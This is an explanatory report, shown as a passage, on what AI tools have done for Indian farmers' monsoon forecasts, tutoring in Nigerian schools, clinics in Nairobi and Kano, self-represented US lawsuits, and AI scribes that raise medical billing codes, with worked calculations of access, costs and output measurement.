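*Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues, 2026) compared six AI models with a leading physics-based one. Nearly all the models, including the physics-based one, predicted the start of the local rains better than historical averages did, up to about 15 days ahead. The test covered too few years to show which model was best, so the clearest advantage of the AI models was that they are cheaper and faster to run. A weather service without a supercomputer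 can run several of them and quickly test them on decades of past monsoons to see which work in its own region.

Beating a historical average is also an easy test, because farmers know more than the average does. In one part of India, the rains start in the week after 26 June in 9% of years. But a farmer who reaches 26 June without rain can rule out every earlier date. Aitken and colleagues calculate that the chance of rain starting in the next week is then 42%:

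P(next week | not yet) = P(next week) / P(not yet)

The figures imply that the rains start after 26 June in about 21% of years, and 9% is a little over two-fifths of that.

Compared with these better-informed expectations, forecasts from the AI models alone were not good enough to send to farmers more than a week ahead. Aitken and colleagues solved this by combining two AI models with a statistical model of what farmers would already expect. The combined model gives the AI rain predictions less weight at times of year when early showers are often followed by a dry spell.

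Each forecast's score was the squared gap between the predicted probability and what happened, so lower is better. A forecast that gives a 70% chance to a week in which the rains do start scores 0.09. For forecasts one week ahead, knowing that the rains had not yet started improved the score by about 10% over the historical average. Adding the AI models improved it by roughly another 15%. This extra benefit was smaller for longer-range forecasts but was still present in forecasts up to four weeks ahead.

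These scores measure accuracy, not income. The Telangana experiment shows what farmers can do with a good forecast, but not what AI adds, because its forecast didn't use AI and gave longer notice than the AI system does.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

The 2025 monsoon was a hard test because it reached mainland India on 24 May, eight days early, and then stalled for more than two weeks. A farmer who took the early arrival as a signal to plant could have lost the crop. Masiwal and colleagues report that both AI models predicted the dry period two to three weeks ahead. The blended forecast was about as accurate as in a normal year, while the historical average did badly.

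The first message came too late in seven forecast areas, where the rains that matter for planting had already begun. Each area was also about 200 kilometres across, so the rains could start at quite different times within it.

The economist Michael Kremer estimates that the programme probably generates more than $100 for farmers for each dollar the government spends, according to PxD, a non-profit partner in the project. Text messages cost so little that even a small average gain could produce that ratio. But Kremer helped to design the forecasts, and the figure is a projection, not a measured result. Farmers in Telangana heard the forecast in person from an interviewer working with a research institute they trusted, whereas those in the 2025 programme, which did not cover Telangana, mostly received a text message they could easily overlook.

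PxD's project record, *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India*, describes a randomised comparison in Odisha. Researchers surveyed 1,007 farmers in areas that received voice calls as well as texts and 1,051 in areas that received only texts. They asked about planting decisions and crop losses, but the record lists no findings. Because both groups received the forecast, the comparison can show whether adding calls helped, but not the effect of the forecast itself.

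The service has continued to grow. Outlook Business reports that India's weather agency has developed its own forecasts, which combine physics-based models with AI to predict the monsoon's start for much smaller areas. By August 2026, AI-based weather advice was reaching 52.8 million farmers, according to IndiAgri's *AI reaches over 5.28 crore farmers, but Centre yet to assess impact* (2026). The government had not yet comprehensively assessed the advice's effect on farming.

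## Does AI serve people who previously went without?

A service gives someone new access only if they would otherwise have gone without it. Some Indian farmers who receive AI-based forecasts, for example, may already have had usable forecasts. The AI tools tested in African schools and clinics mostly added to services people already had. In American courts, chatbots appear to have brought in many people who would not otherwise have sued, though few of them clearly win.

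### New access and substitution

Suppose 1,000 people take a legal problem to a chatbot that gives good advice 70% of the time. Without it, 300 would have hired a lawyer, who gives good advice 90% of the time. Another 500 would have asked a friend, who gives good advice 40% of the time, and 200 would have given up.

Only those 200 people have new access. The number who get good advice rises from 470 to 700. Of the people who would have given up, 140 now get good advice. Among those who would have asked a friend, 150 more get it. Among the 300 who would have hired a lawyer, 60 fewer get good advice, although all 300 save the fee.

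The result depends heavily on what the chatbot is compared with. If all 1,000 people would have had a lawyer, the chatbot would reduce the number who get good advice by 200. If they would all have given up, it would increase that number by 700. The fair comparison is with what each person would have done without the chatbot, which nobody can observe directly. A randomised trial estimates this from a comparison group that doesn't get the AI.

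### After-school lessons in Nigeria

In *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025) tested a World Bank tutoring programme in Benin City, Nigeria. In June and July 2024, pupils aged about 15 at nine public schools could attend two 90-minute English sessions a week after school, for six weeks. They worked in pairs with Microsoft Copilot, a free chatbot that then ran on GPT-4. Teachers supplied an opening prompt on a curriculum topic and kept pupils on task, but did not teach directly.

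About half of the eligible pupils volunteered. A lottery gave places to 657 of them, while the other 671 continued with their ordinary classes. Those with places attended 72% of the sessions on average.

In a written test at the end, pupils offered a place scored 0.24 standard deviations higher in English, enough to move an average pupil to about the 59th percentile. Their overall score was 0.31 higher, but that included questions about AI and digital skills. They also scored 0.21 higher in the schools' own English exam, which is stronger evidence of useful learning because it covered the whole year's work.

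Only 64% of the pupils offered a place and 50% of the others took the final test, so the two groups may no longer have been alike. De Simone and colleagues calculated a range of effects that allows for this, and the whole range was positive. The result also depends partly on one large school, without which the overall gain falls from 0.31 to 0.16.

These pupils already had English lessons, but they gained access to tutoring. The programme could reach only schools with computer labs, and power cuts and internet failures were common even in those schools. Pupils with better earlier marks or from better-off homes gained more. According to The Context's *DeepMind's Sierra Leone RCT* (2026), maths scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations in an eight-week trial of Google's Gemini with 1,763 pupils in Sierra Leone, and the strongest pupils also gained most there. Such tutoring may help most pupils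 while widening the gap between them.

De Simone and colleagues estimate a gain equal to 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling, and a return of 3.2 years per $100. These figures imply a cost of about $47 to $63 per pupil, or roughly $3 for each hour of tutoring offered. The chatbot itself was free, so the money presumably went on expenses such as staff, training and internet access. Teachers warned pupils that the chatbot could give false or biased answers. The test scores reflect any harm from such answers but don't show how common those answers were.

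### How much of the gain came from AI?

The trial can't separate the chatbot's effect from that of extra teaching time, because the comparison group had no additional lessons. The pupils who used the chatbot had up to 18 more hours of English, with a teacher in the room and a partner to work with. Isolating the chatbot's effect would require a third group that had the same sessions without it. If that group gained 0.15 standard deviations in English, the chatbot would account for the remaining 0.09.

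Older software has produced similar results. De Simone and colleagues cite an after-school programme in India that used technology to tailor lessons to each pupil, without a chatbot. Over four and a half months, it raised scores by 0.37 standard deviations in maths and 0.23 in Hindi.

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, did keep study time equal. They gave 210 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students who were allowed to use AI scored 0.25 standard deviations higher on a test taken without it, and the advantage lasted at least a week. They spent less time drafting and more time reading and looking for information.

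AI can therefore help people learn more in the same time. But students in the AI group were more likely to break the rules during the test, which may have inflated their scores. Most students at the college already used AI, so they may have been better at using it than Nigerian pupils who were new to computers.

### A second pair of eyes in Nairobi

Penda Health runs 16 low-cost private clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training and an internship but is not a doctor. Penda added an AI tool to its electronic records. The tool checks the officer's notes during the visit and shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow alert for a moderate concern, or a red alert for a serious one. The officer makes the final decision.

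Two studies gave the tool to about half of the officers, chosen at random. The first was *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, funded it and helped analyse it. The second was a formal trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026).

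| | First study | Later trial |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 39,849 | 9,347 |
| Quality of diagnosis, judged from notes | 16% fewer errors | Odds of an appropriate diagnosis 74% higher |
| Quality of treatment, judged from notes | 13% fewer errors | Odds of an appropriate plan 71% higher |
| Patients who did badly, with AI | 3.8% not feeling better after 8 days | 2.2% treatment failure within 14 days |
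| Patients who did badly, without AI | 4.3% | 2.0% |
| Median time with clinician, with and without AI | 16.4 and 13.0 minutes | 11 and 11 minutes |

The notes improved in both studies, but neither found a clear benefit to patients. Many errors also remained. The first study's figures imply that doctors found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without AI and 49% with it.

The trial's treatment failure rate was slightly higher with AI, yet NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reports a 23% decrease. The decrease comes from an analysis that adjusts for differences between clinics and between officers. The adjustment matters because clinics contributed unevenly to the two groups. One clinic supplied 329 patients to the AI group and 24 to the other, while another supplied 90 and 585. The adjusted result is still uncertain, ranging from 13 fewer failures per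 1,000 patients to 1 more. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 patients.

Patients' behaviour is a poor guide to the quality of their care. In the first study, 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines went elsewhere for more treatment, compared with 12.3% of other patients. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients judge a visit partly by whether they get the medicines they think they need.

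In the trial, experts reviewed 1,000 pieces of the AI's advice that came with red alerts. They judged 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate and over 90% safe and appropriate, but officers fully followed only about a fifth of the advice. Good advice that officers don't follow may therefore be a bigger problem than bad advice.

Running the model cost 4 cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents lower. The 4 cents doesn't include the computers, records system and staff training that the tool needs.

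The trial did not measure access. Its patients had already reached a clinic, and they would have seen a clinical officer with or without AI. The tool could reduce access if it made visits longer. At the median times in the first study, an officer could see 4.6 patients an hour without AI and 3.7 with it. The later trial found no such slowdown.

### Better notes without better decisions

Some patients have no doctor or clinical officer nearby. In parts of rural Nigeria, their main source of care may be a community health worker with a three-year diploma. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could improve such workers' decisions at two private clinics in the city of Kano (*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*).

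A health worker examined each patient and wrote a care plan, then revised it after reading an AI model's comments. A doctor examined the same patient separately, provided the actual treatment, and later compared the original and revised plans without knowing which was which. The study covered 660 visits, but the doctors' ratings cover only 491 of them because of a labelling error.

The health workers liked the AI's advice and changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. Outside doctors who read only the notes preferred the AI-assisted plans. But the doctors who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement, and the revised plans were no closer to those doctors' own plans. The AI led health workers to drop malaria tests that would have been negative, but also to add unnecessary tests for anaemia and urinary infections.

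Neither the AI nor a reviewer who reads the note has information that the health worker failed to notice or write down. The AI can therefore make a plan more consistent with an incomplete note without making it right for the patient. When Abaluck and colleagues gave the AI the symptoms that the doctor had recorded, its advice improved, but the improvement closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the doctors'. The health workers were also barely better than chance at choosing which advice to follow.

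This is a reason to be cautious about the fall in errors at Penda, where reviewers also judged errors from notes. Abaluck and colleagues compared health workers with and without AI, which is the relevant comparison for a patient who can't see a doctor. Their result suggests this kind of AI advice would do little for that patient.

### Lawsuits without lawyers

Americans can represent themselves in court, but the documents they need are hard to draft without professional expertise (*The New Pro Se*, 2026). Chatbots can write a passable draft at almost no cost. The best evidence of their effect comes from *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026), which studied over 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. In the table, years are fiscal years, and outcomes are for self-represented cases that ended within 180 days.

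| | Before chatbots | With chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Self-represented cases a year | 23,210 (2005–22) | 41,490 (2025) |
| Share of all cases | about 11% | 16.8% (2025) |
| Cases where only the plaintiff had no lawyer | 19,705 (2015–22) | 39,167 (2025) |
| Cases where only the defendant had no lawyer | 4,650 (2015–22) | 3,896 (2025) |
| Outcome: dismissed by a judge | about 60% | 63% |
| Outcome: settled | about 20% | 23% |
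| Outcome: clear loss | 19% | 13% |
| Outcome: clear win | under 1% | under 1% |

Many of the extra plaintiffs are probably new to the courts. If they had switched from hiring lawyers to representing themselves, the number of cases with lawyers should have fallen, and it did not. Some may still have switched while other clients took their place, so the rise of about 18,000 cases a year is not an exact measure of new access.

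Several patterns point to AI as a cause. The number of cases rose above its earlier peak in all but six states. The rise was concentrated in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, where drafting a complaint is a large part of the work, and was almost absent in patent law. In random samples, an AI-text detector flagged 1 of 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022 and 18% of those from early 2026. That sample also includes complaints written by lawyers. Shah and Levy don't claim to have proved that AI caused the rise, because everyone gained access to chatbots at the same time, leaving no comparison group.

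The records don't include income, so it is unclear how many of the new plaintiffs could not have afforded a lawyer. Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* describes a Google engineering manager with no legal training who used AI to draft complaints with his son. The manager called AI "a game changer" for people who, like him, speak English as a second language.

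The number of defendants without lawyers can't show whether chatbots helped them respond, because people don't choose to be sued.

*The New Pro Se* also found that AI-assisted drafting was not associated with better results in court. But someone who would not otherwise have sued can benefit even if the success rate stays the same. Self-represented cases that settled within 180 days rose from about 390 a quarter to over 900. Some of these plaintiffs may have received money they were owed. In other cases, the defendant may have paid to avoid the cost of fighting a weak claim, which is a transfer rather than a social benefit.

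Dismissals also doubled, from about 1,200 a quarter to over 2,500. The standard filing fee is $405, and a plaintiff whose case fails may have spent months on it. Colbert (2026), in *The Surge of Pro Se Plaintiffs*, reports that the filings reaching a Minneapolis law firm that represents defendants were getting longer and looked more professional, but were still legally unsound. A chatbot that makes a weak claim look convincing may encourage someone to pursue a case they would be better off dropping.

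### Do more lawsuits lengthen the queue?

So far, self-represented cases are not taking longer. Shah and Levy found that courts resolved about the same share of them within 180 days as before the pandemic. But courts can have more open cases even if each one takes the same time:

open cases = new cases per year × average duration in years

If cases last a year on average, a rise from 23,210 to 41,490 new cases a year eventually adds 18,280 open cases.

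Each case also creates more work. By mid-2025, the average self-represented case had 23.3 motions, responses, orders and other entries in the court's record after 180 days, up from 16.9. Because the number of cases also rose, the total per court was 158% higher than before chatbots. Cases with lawyers on both sides also had more entries, perhaps because lawyers use AI too. Courts can't easily hire more judges to keep up, because Congress fixes the number.

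The opposing side in a lawsuit must also pay its lawyers to respond, so an extra lawsuit costs everyone involved far more than the low price of a chatbot. Strom (2026), in *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*, reports a law firm's finding that self-represented employment lawsuits rose by 49% in 2025.

The increase has continued, with 29,323 new self-represented cases in 2026 as of May, according to eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026). The effect may be larger in state and local courts, which handle over 90% of civil cases and have simpler rules, but Shah and Levy have not yet measured it there.

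### What happens when a pilot expands

De Simone and colleagues estimate that a full school year of their programme would raise scores by 1.2 to 2.2 standard deviations, depending on attendance. For this estimate, they assume that each extra session would help as much as those in the six-week pilot.

A longer programme produced far smaller gains. *One Click Away* reports a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools of Khanmigo, an AI tutor that coaches pupils through maths problems without giving them the answers. Khanmigo raised scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about as much as ordinary practice on the Khan Academy website. At that rate, a gain of 1.2 standard deviations would take at least 15 years. The schools used Khanmigo in existing remedial lessons, so none of the gain came from extra teaching time. American pupils also had other good ways to learn maths, which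 left less for an AI tutor to add.

Many pupils don't use an AI tutor unless someone encourages them. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) describes two American trials in which younger children had set times to use an AI reading program. Nearly half of those without a human tutor never opened it, and the rest averaged two to five minutes a week. Tutors who sat with the children to keep them engaged raised weekly use by one to four minutes.

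The Nigerian pupils were volunteers, and they had a teacher in the room. A larger programme would need many more teachers. If 300,000 pupils took part in groups of 30, each of the 10,000 groups would need 12 supervised sessions over six weeks, or 120,000 in total. A country with too few teachers might have to take some away from other work.

Penda's clinics needed similar support. In the first month, when officers had training but no regular coaching, they made only 4% fewer treatment errors with AI, a difference that could be due to chance. The reduction reached 13% after managers began to coach officers and show them how their responses to alerts compared with their colleagues'. A clinic that installs the software without this support may get much less from it.

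Mateen told NPR that he is working to bring the tool to health systems around the world. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the tool might help more in clinics with lower standards than Penda's, which have more room to improve. But the health workers in Kano also had much room to improve, and AI advice made their decisions only a little better.

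## Why can a time-saving tool raise medical bills?

An AI scribe records the conversation between a doctor and a patient and drafts the medical note for the doctor to check. American insurers pay more for complex visits, and doctors' notes serve as evidence of that complexity. A scribe that writes fuller notes can therefore raise the price of a visit, even if the patient gets the same care.

### How much time do scribes save?

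American doctors spend about 2.3 hours on documentation for every 8 hours of patient care, according to *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026). Scribes have so far saved only a small part of that time.

The strongest evidence comes from a randomised trial at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025). For two months from November 2024, 238 doctors in 14 specialties had either Microsoft's DAX Copilot, Nabla, or no scribe. Nabla reduced the time doctors spent in their notes by 9.5% compared with no scribe (95% confidence interval from a 2% to a 17% reduction). The reduction with DAX was 1.7%, which could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval from a 9% reduction to a 6% increase). The two intervals overlap widely, so the trial doesn't establish that Nabla is better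 than DAX.

Doctors used each scribe in only about a third of their visits. If all of Nabla's time saving came from those visits, it cut note time in them by about 32% (9.5% divided by 0.295). Doctors with scribes also reported less exhaustion, but they occasionally found clinically significant errors in the drafts.

Rotenstein and colleagues studied 8,581 clinicians at five academic health systems between June 2023 and August 2025, of whom 1,809 received an AI scribe. Using difference-in-differences, they estimated that a scribe saved 16 minutes of documentation time per eight hours of scheduled patient time. At that rate, a doctor with 20 hours of appointments a week would save 40 minutes a week. *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use*, a summary from Mass General Brigham, one of the five systems, calls the 16 minutes a daily saving, which would come to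 80 minutes over a five-day week. That would overstate the saving for the many academic doctors who see patients for only part of the week.

The total time doctors spent in the electronic record fell by only 13 minutes, perhaps because they used some of the time saved to check notes or answer patients' messages. Their work outside scheduled hours did not clearly change.

Clinicians with scribes also had 0.49 more visits a week than expected from the comparison group, an increase of 1.7%. Before adjustment, visits fell in both groups, from 28.2 to 26.8 a week among clinicians with scribes and from 26.3 to 24.5 among the rest. The increase therefore means that visits fell less among clinicians with scribes, so patients would not necessarily have found it easier to get an appointment.

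### More visits or more money per visit?

Hannah Neprash, a health economist at the University of Minnesota, says in NIHCM's *Exclusive Interview with the Researcher* that an AI scribe costs $300 to $500 per user per month. She expects that clinics may try to recover the cost by pressing doctors to see more patients. They can also bill more for each visit.

*Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) compared 698 doctors who adopted an AI scribe with 867 who did not, across 1.2 million visits at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). The study measured billing in relative value units, the points that Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, uses to set payments. More demanding services earn more units, and each unit was worth about $32 in 2025.

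Doctors with scribes billed 1.81 more units a week and had 0.80 more visits. At Medicare's prices, the extra units were worth $3,044 a year per doctor. UCSF gives the increases as 5.8% for units and 2.8% for visits, which makes it possible to separate the two sources of revenue:

units per week = visits per week × units per visit

1.058 = 1.028 × 1.029

Roughly half of the extra revenue therefore came from more visits and half from higher billing per visit. The study's direct estimate of 0.04 more units per visit would put the billing share nearer 60%. The split is approximate because the confidence interval for extra visits runs from 0.05 to 1.56 a week.

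The additional visits, about 42 a year per doctor, gave patients more care. The higher billing per visit reflected more care only if the visits improved. Holmgren and colleagues adjusted for the length of visits and patients' recorded illnesses, so longer appointments probably don't explain the higher billing. They could not tell whether doctors were providing more services, coding more accurately or overbilling. Doctors also chose whether to use a scribe, and those who did may have differed in other ways from those who didn't.

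Companies that sell scribes promise much larger returns. *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026) cites one company that advertises an extra $13,000 per clinician a year. *Administrative AI* (2026), by the Peterson Health Technology Institute, a non-profit that evaluates health technology, describes a health system that gained $1,004 per provider per month. That figure comes from a document distributed by Suki, which sells scribes.

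| | Dollars per clinician per year |
|---|---|
| Extra revenue, five academic systems (Rotenstein and colleagues) | about 2,000 |
| Extra revenue, UCSF (Holmgren and colleagues) | 3,044 |
| Extra revenue, health system in Suki's document | about 12,000 |
| Extra revenue, one vendor's advertising | 13,000 |
| Cost of a scribe (Neprash) | 3,600–6,000 |

Academic estimates put the revenue a scribe brings in below its typical price. Those estimates use Medicare's rates, and Rotenstein and colleagues consider theirs a conservative lower bound. But a clinic that saves only a few minutes a day has a clear financial reason to want a scribe that also raises the bills it sends.

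### How a fuller note supports a higher-paying code

American doctors bill most office visits at levels numbered up to 5. Since 2021, the level has depended on either the complexity of the doctor's decisions or the total time spent. Suppose a patient with diabetes and high blood pressure comes in with a sore throat. The doctor treats the throat and adjusts the blood pressure medicine, but writes down only the sore throat, which supports level 3. If an AI scribe records the whole conversation, the same visit may qualify for level 4.

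Hospitals have a similar incentive. Insurers usually pay a fixed amount for a hospital stay, based on the diagnosis, and more if the patient has complications. Software can search laboratory results and notes for diagnoses that staff would have missed or left out of the bill.

Coding intensity, the share of visits billed under codes that pay more, has risen at hospitals that use AI scribes. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing* examined six large health systems that had announced their adoption of the tools. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of visits billed at level 4 or 5 rose by 7 to 12 percentage points for established patients and by 13 to 20 points for new ones. At one system, the share for new patients reached 80%.

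These figures can't show how much scribes contributed, because the study has no comparison group. It starts in 2018, years before most hospitals had scribes, and spans the 2021 rule change, which made a visit's billing level depend less on the patient's history and physical examination. Billing levels were also rising elsewhere. In an earlier analysis, Trilliant Health found that the share of established patients' visits to doctors' offices billed at level 4 rose from 38.5% to 45.0% between 2018 and 2023.

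### The insurers' 2.3 billion dollars

Blue Health Intelligence, the data company of the Blue Cross and Blue Shield health insurers, makes a larger claim. It estimates that $663 million of inpatient spending "may be tied to" AI coding tools, according to Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing*. At least another $1.67 billion of outpatient spending may be linked to more aggressive coding. News reports usually omit the "may", add the two figures and attribute $2.3 billion to AI.

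Wennberg and colleagues, who work for the company, calculated what insurers would have paid for hospital stays if the share billed as complex had remained at its 2022–23 level, and subtracted that from what insurers did pay. Suppose a simple stay costs $10,000 and a complex one $15,000. If the complex share of 100 stays rises from 50% to 55%, the total bill rises by $25,000 even though neither price has changed.

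Most of the evidence that care had not changed comes from childbirth. Some hospitals increased their diagnoses of anaemia caused by blood loss from 4.0% of maternity stays in 2022 to 12.3% in early 2025. Blood transfusions, a common treatment, rose only from 0.8% to 1.2%. At the other hospitals, the diagnosis rate rose only slightly, from 7.9% to 8.2%.

A missing transfusion doesn't prove that a diagnosis was wrong. Shawn Stack of the Healthcare Financial Management Association points out in its *Payer study* (2026) that doctors treat many cases with iron or observation. One insurer's audit provides stronger evidence of overbilling. It found that fewer than 20% of the cases checked at one hospital system met the clinical criteria. But the insurer chose that system because its codes had risen unusually fast, so the result is weak evidence about typical hospitals.

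The link to AI is also indirect. The association looked for hospitals nationwide whose billing patterns matched those of known AI users, which could include hospitals that had changed their billing without using AI. Hospitals were also billing Medicare for increasingly severe cases from 2014 to 2019, before modern AI scribes existed.

In a new estimate published in September 2026, the association put the added costs at $942 million through 2025 (Emerson, 2026, *Hospitals say they're losing the AI billing war*). The figure covers three years, and about 70% of it comes from secondary diagnoses (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add*). The insurers in the March analysis cover about 62 million people. If the new estimate covers at least as many, the cost is no more than about $5 per member a year.

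### Overbilling now or underbilling before?

Hospitals and insurers largely agree in private that AI scribes lead to higher billing codes, but they disagree about whether those codes are correct. Trang (2026), writing for STAT News, quotes Caroline Pearson, director of the Peterson Health Technology Institute, on what she heard at a meeting of both sides: "it's quite clear scribes are increasing coding intensity".

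The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) argues that patients are older and sicker, that simpler cases have moved out of hospitals, and that AI makes coding more accurate. It cites a 5% rise between 2019 and 2024 in the case-mix index, a standard measure of how complex hospitals' cases are. But the index is calculated from the diagnoses hospitals record, so more intensive coding would raise it even if patients were no sicker.

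The association also accuses insurers of hypocrisy. Private insurers that run Medicare Advantage plans receive more public money when their members have more recorded diagnoses. A congressional advisory body reported in 2025 that such coding had contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to these plans. This weakens the insurers' moral case, but it does not show whether hospitals' codes are accurate.

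Trilliant Health thinks doctors used to bill too little because their notes were incomplete or they feared being accused of fraud. It considers fraud an unlikely explanation, since similar increases at unrelated health systems would require some kind of conspiracy. But billing codes could become too high at many hospitals without a conspiracy, if their software suggests the highest code a note could support and busy doctors accept the suggestion.

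An auditor could in principle settle the matter by comparing bills with recordings of the visits. Trilliant Health says this evidence exists, but it may not be kept for long. *AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare* (Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin, 2026) studies a hospital network where the scribe's recordings are kept for only 30 days.

Medicare claims could provide broader evidence because they cover many health systems under one set of payment rules. The UCSF and multi-hospital studies used Medicare's prices but did not examine its spending. Neprash is using Medicare claims to study how scribes affect visits, coding and spending, according to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health. Her grant runs through December 2026.

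Spending rises even if every new code is correct, because the clinic now receives more for giving the patient with the sore throat the same care as before. If the old payment was too low, the new one is fairer to the clinic, but the extra money still comes from whoever pays the bill.

### Who pays the higher bill?

Suppose a visit is billed one level higher and costs $40 more. A patient who has not reached their deductible, the amount they must pay before insurance contributes, pays the whole $40. A patient who owes 20% of each bill pays $8, and the insurer pays the other $32. If the insurer expects many such bills, it will raise premiums for employers and members, including members who never see a doctor.

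Some patients could get a bill they didn't expect. American insurance usually covers a preventive check-up in full. Neprash warns that a scribe may record enough discussion of a health problem to turn the check-up into a visit that the patient has to help pay for.

The accounting firm PwC forecasts that medical costs for employers' health plans will rise by 9% in 2027, the fastest rate in 17 years. According to DHI's *Ambient AI scribes are boosting provider revenue* (2026), nearly 70% of the insurance actuaries PwC consulted put AI documentation and coding among their top three causes. But the actuaries ranked causes by how far each departed from its past trend, and labour, supplies and the amount of care people use still account for more of the 9%.

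Insurers have begun to pay less for the higher codes. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025) describe in *Policy brief* how Cigna started automatically lowering many level 4 and 5 claims by one level in October 2025 unless the records clearly supported the original code. Such reductions average about $50 a visit, according to the Advisory Board (2026). Holmgren and colleagues found no rise in denied claims at UCSF, but their data end in April 2025, and paying a claim at a lower level is not an outright denial.

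Automatic cuts can also hurt clinics that never raised their codes. When an insurer lowers its rates for everyone, doctors without scribes lose money, and they are more likely to work in small, rural or independent practices. Dai and colleagues expect that late adopters may miss the temporary gain and then face the lower rates that follow. If a rural clinic closes or sees fewer patients as a result, people who rely on it would have less access to care.

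### How a billing contest uses up a saving

A clinic and an insurer can each have good reason to buy AI even if both would be better off without it. Suppose a billing tool costs either side $100 a month per doctor. If only one side has it, that side wins $300 from the other. If both have it, neither wins anything, and each has still spent $100.

| | Insurer has no AI | Insurer has AI |
|---|---|---|
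| Clinic has no AI | Clinic $0, insurer $0 | Clinic −$300, insurer +$200 |
| Clinic has AI | Clinic +$200, insurer −$300 | Clinic −$100, insurer −$100 |

The clinic and the insurer are each better off with the tool whatever the other does, so both buy it, and each loses $100. If the clinic's tool also saves $150 of doctors' time, the two sides together are still $50 worse off. The software companies receive the $200, and patients may eventually pay for it through fees and premiums.

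A similar contest occurs before treatment. Insurers often require prior authorisation, where a doctor must get their approval for a scan or drug in advance. Each round of a request costs the insurer $40 to $50 and the doctor's side $20 to $30, according to the Peterson Health Technology Institute. If AI halves a combined cost of $70 per round but the average request goes from one round to three, the total rises from $70 to $105.

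Participants at the institute's January 2026 workshop had already seen such "bot wars", in which the two sides' software sends messages back and forth. Patients may wait longer for treatment while these exchanges continue. The institute found no evidence yet that AI had lowered the average cost of a request once the price of the AI was included.

AI can also prevent disputes if both sides use the same information from the start. Optum says its system, which checks drug requests during the visit, reduced appeals by 88% in a pilot at the Cleveland Clinic. This approach would be hard to expand because insurers' rules differ so much. Four large American insurers together require prior authorisation for more than 5,000 procedure codes, but all four require it for only 3% of those codes.

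Companies that sell billing tools blame the payment system for rising costs, according to *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (LaPointe, 2026). Pearson similarly argues in *Why fee-for-service could push AI's health care costs up, not down* (Shryock, 2026) that whether AI lowers costs will depend on payment models. A clinic paid a fixed amount per patient would gain nothing from a higher visit code. But if the payment is larger for sicker patients, as in Medicare Advantage, whoever receives it gains from recording more diagnoses.

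Insurers could also pay less for the codes that have become more common. If better notes move half of all level 3 visits to level 4, an insurer could reduce what it pays for both levels until the average visit costs the same as before. Clinics that still write short notes would earn less, unless the insurer limited the cuts to clinics whose codes had suddenly risen.

### More medical care or higher prices?

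The shift to higher codes also affects measures of medical output. Suppose a clinic charges $90 for a level 3 visit and $130 for a level 4 visit. Out of 100 visits, the number billed at level 4 rises from 40 to 50, and the rest are billed at level 3. The measured growth in output depends on whether the price index tracks the price of each code or the average price per visit.

| | Spending | Price index | Real output |
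|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $10,600 | 100 | $10,600 |
| After, with an index of code prices | $11,000 | 100 | $11,000 |
| After, with an index of the average visit's price | $11,000 | 103.8 | $10,600 |

The official US producer price index for doctors' offices works broadly like the first kind, because it tracks payments for the same billed services over time. A move from level 3 to level 4 therefore tends to count as more output, not a higher price. Wennberg and colleagues also separate coding changes from price changes, but they regard the extra spending as waste.

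The official method is correct if doctors now do more for their patients. If doctors have changed only their notes, the method overstates output and hides a price rise. If doctors used to bill too little, the new output figure may be right and the old one too low, but the measured growth between them is still not real.

Insurers' countermeasures could add another error. If an insurer pays only $90 for a visit billed at level 4, an index that follows the billed code may record a price cut from $130 to $90, even though the patient had the same visit at the same price as before the clinic started using the scribe.

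Studies that measure doctors' productivity in billing units have the same problem. Aslim and colleagues followed 1,868 doctors at a hospital network that introduced a scribe in stages. They report that it raised productivity by about 20%, or roughly 35 units a month, but from their stated average of 226.8 units before the scribe, that increase would be about 15%.

The three economists argue that the higher billing codes reflect care doctors actually delivered, because the scribe records each visit more completely. But if doctors were already delivering that care without billing for it, recording it doesn't make them more productive.

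Aslim and colleagues also found that each doctor had five or six more appointments a month and about three more visits at level 4 or 5. In their data, a level 3 visit earns 1.30 units and a level 5 visit earns 2.80. Six extra level 5 visits, plus three existing visits raised from level 3 to level 5, would add about 21 units. The other 14 must come from something else, such as procedures. The extra appointments are the most reliable sign of a benefit to patients, because their number doesn't depend on how detailed the notes are.

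## What are free AI tools worth to their users?

Most people who use a chatbot pay nothing for it, so GDP misses most of what they gain. Economists who surveyed American users in March 2026 put that gain at $172 billion a year. The estimate falls to about $16 billion when based on the median user's answer instead of the average.

### Why GDP misses a free chatbot

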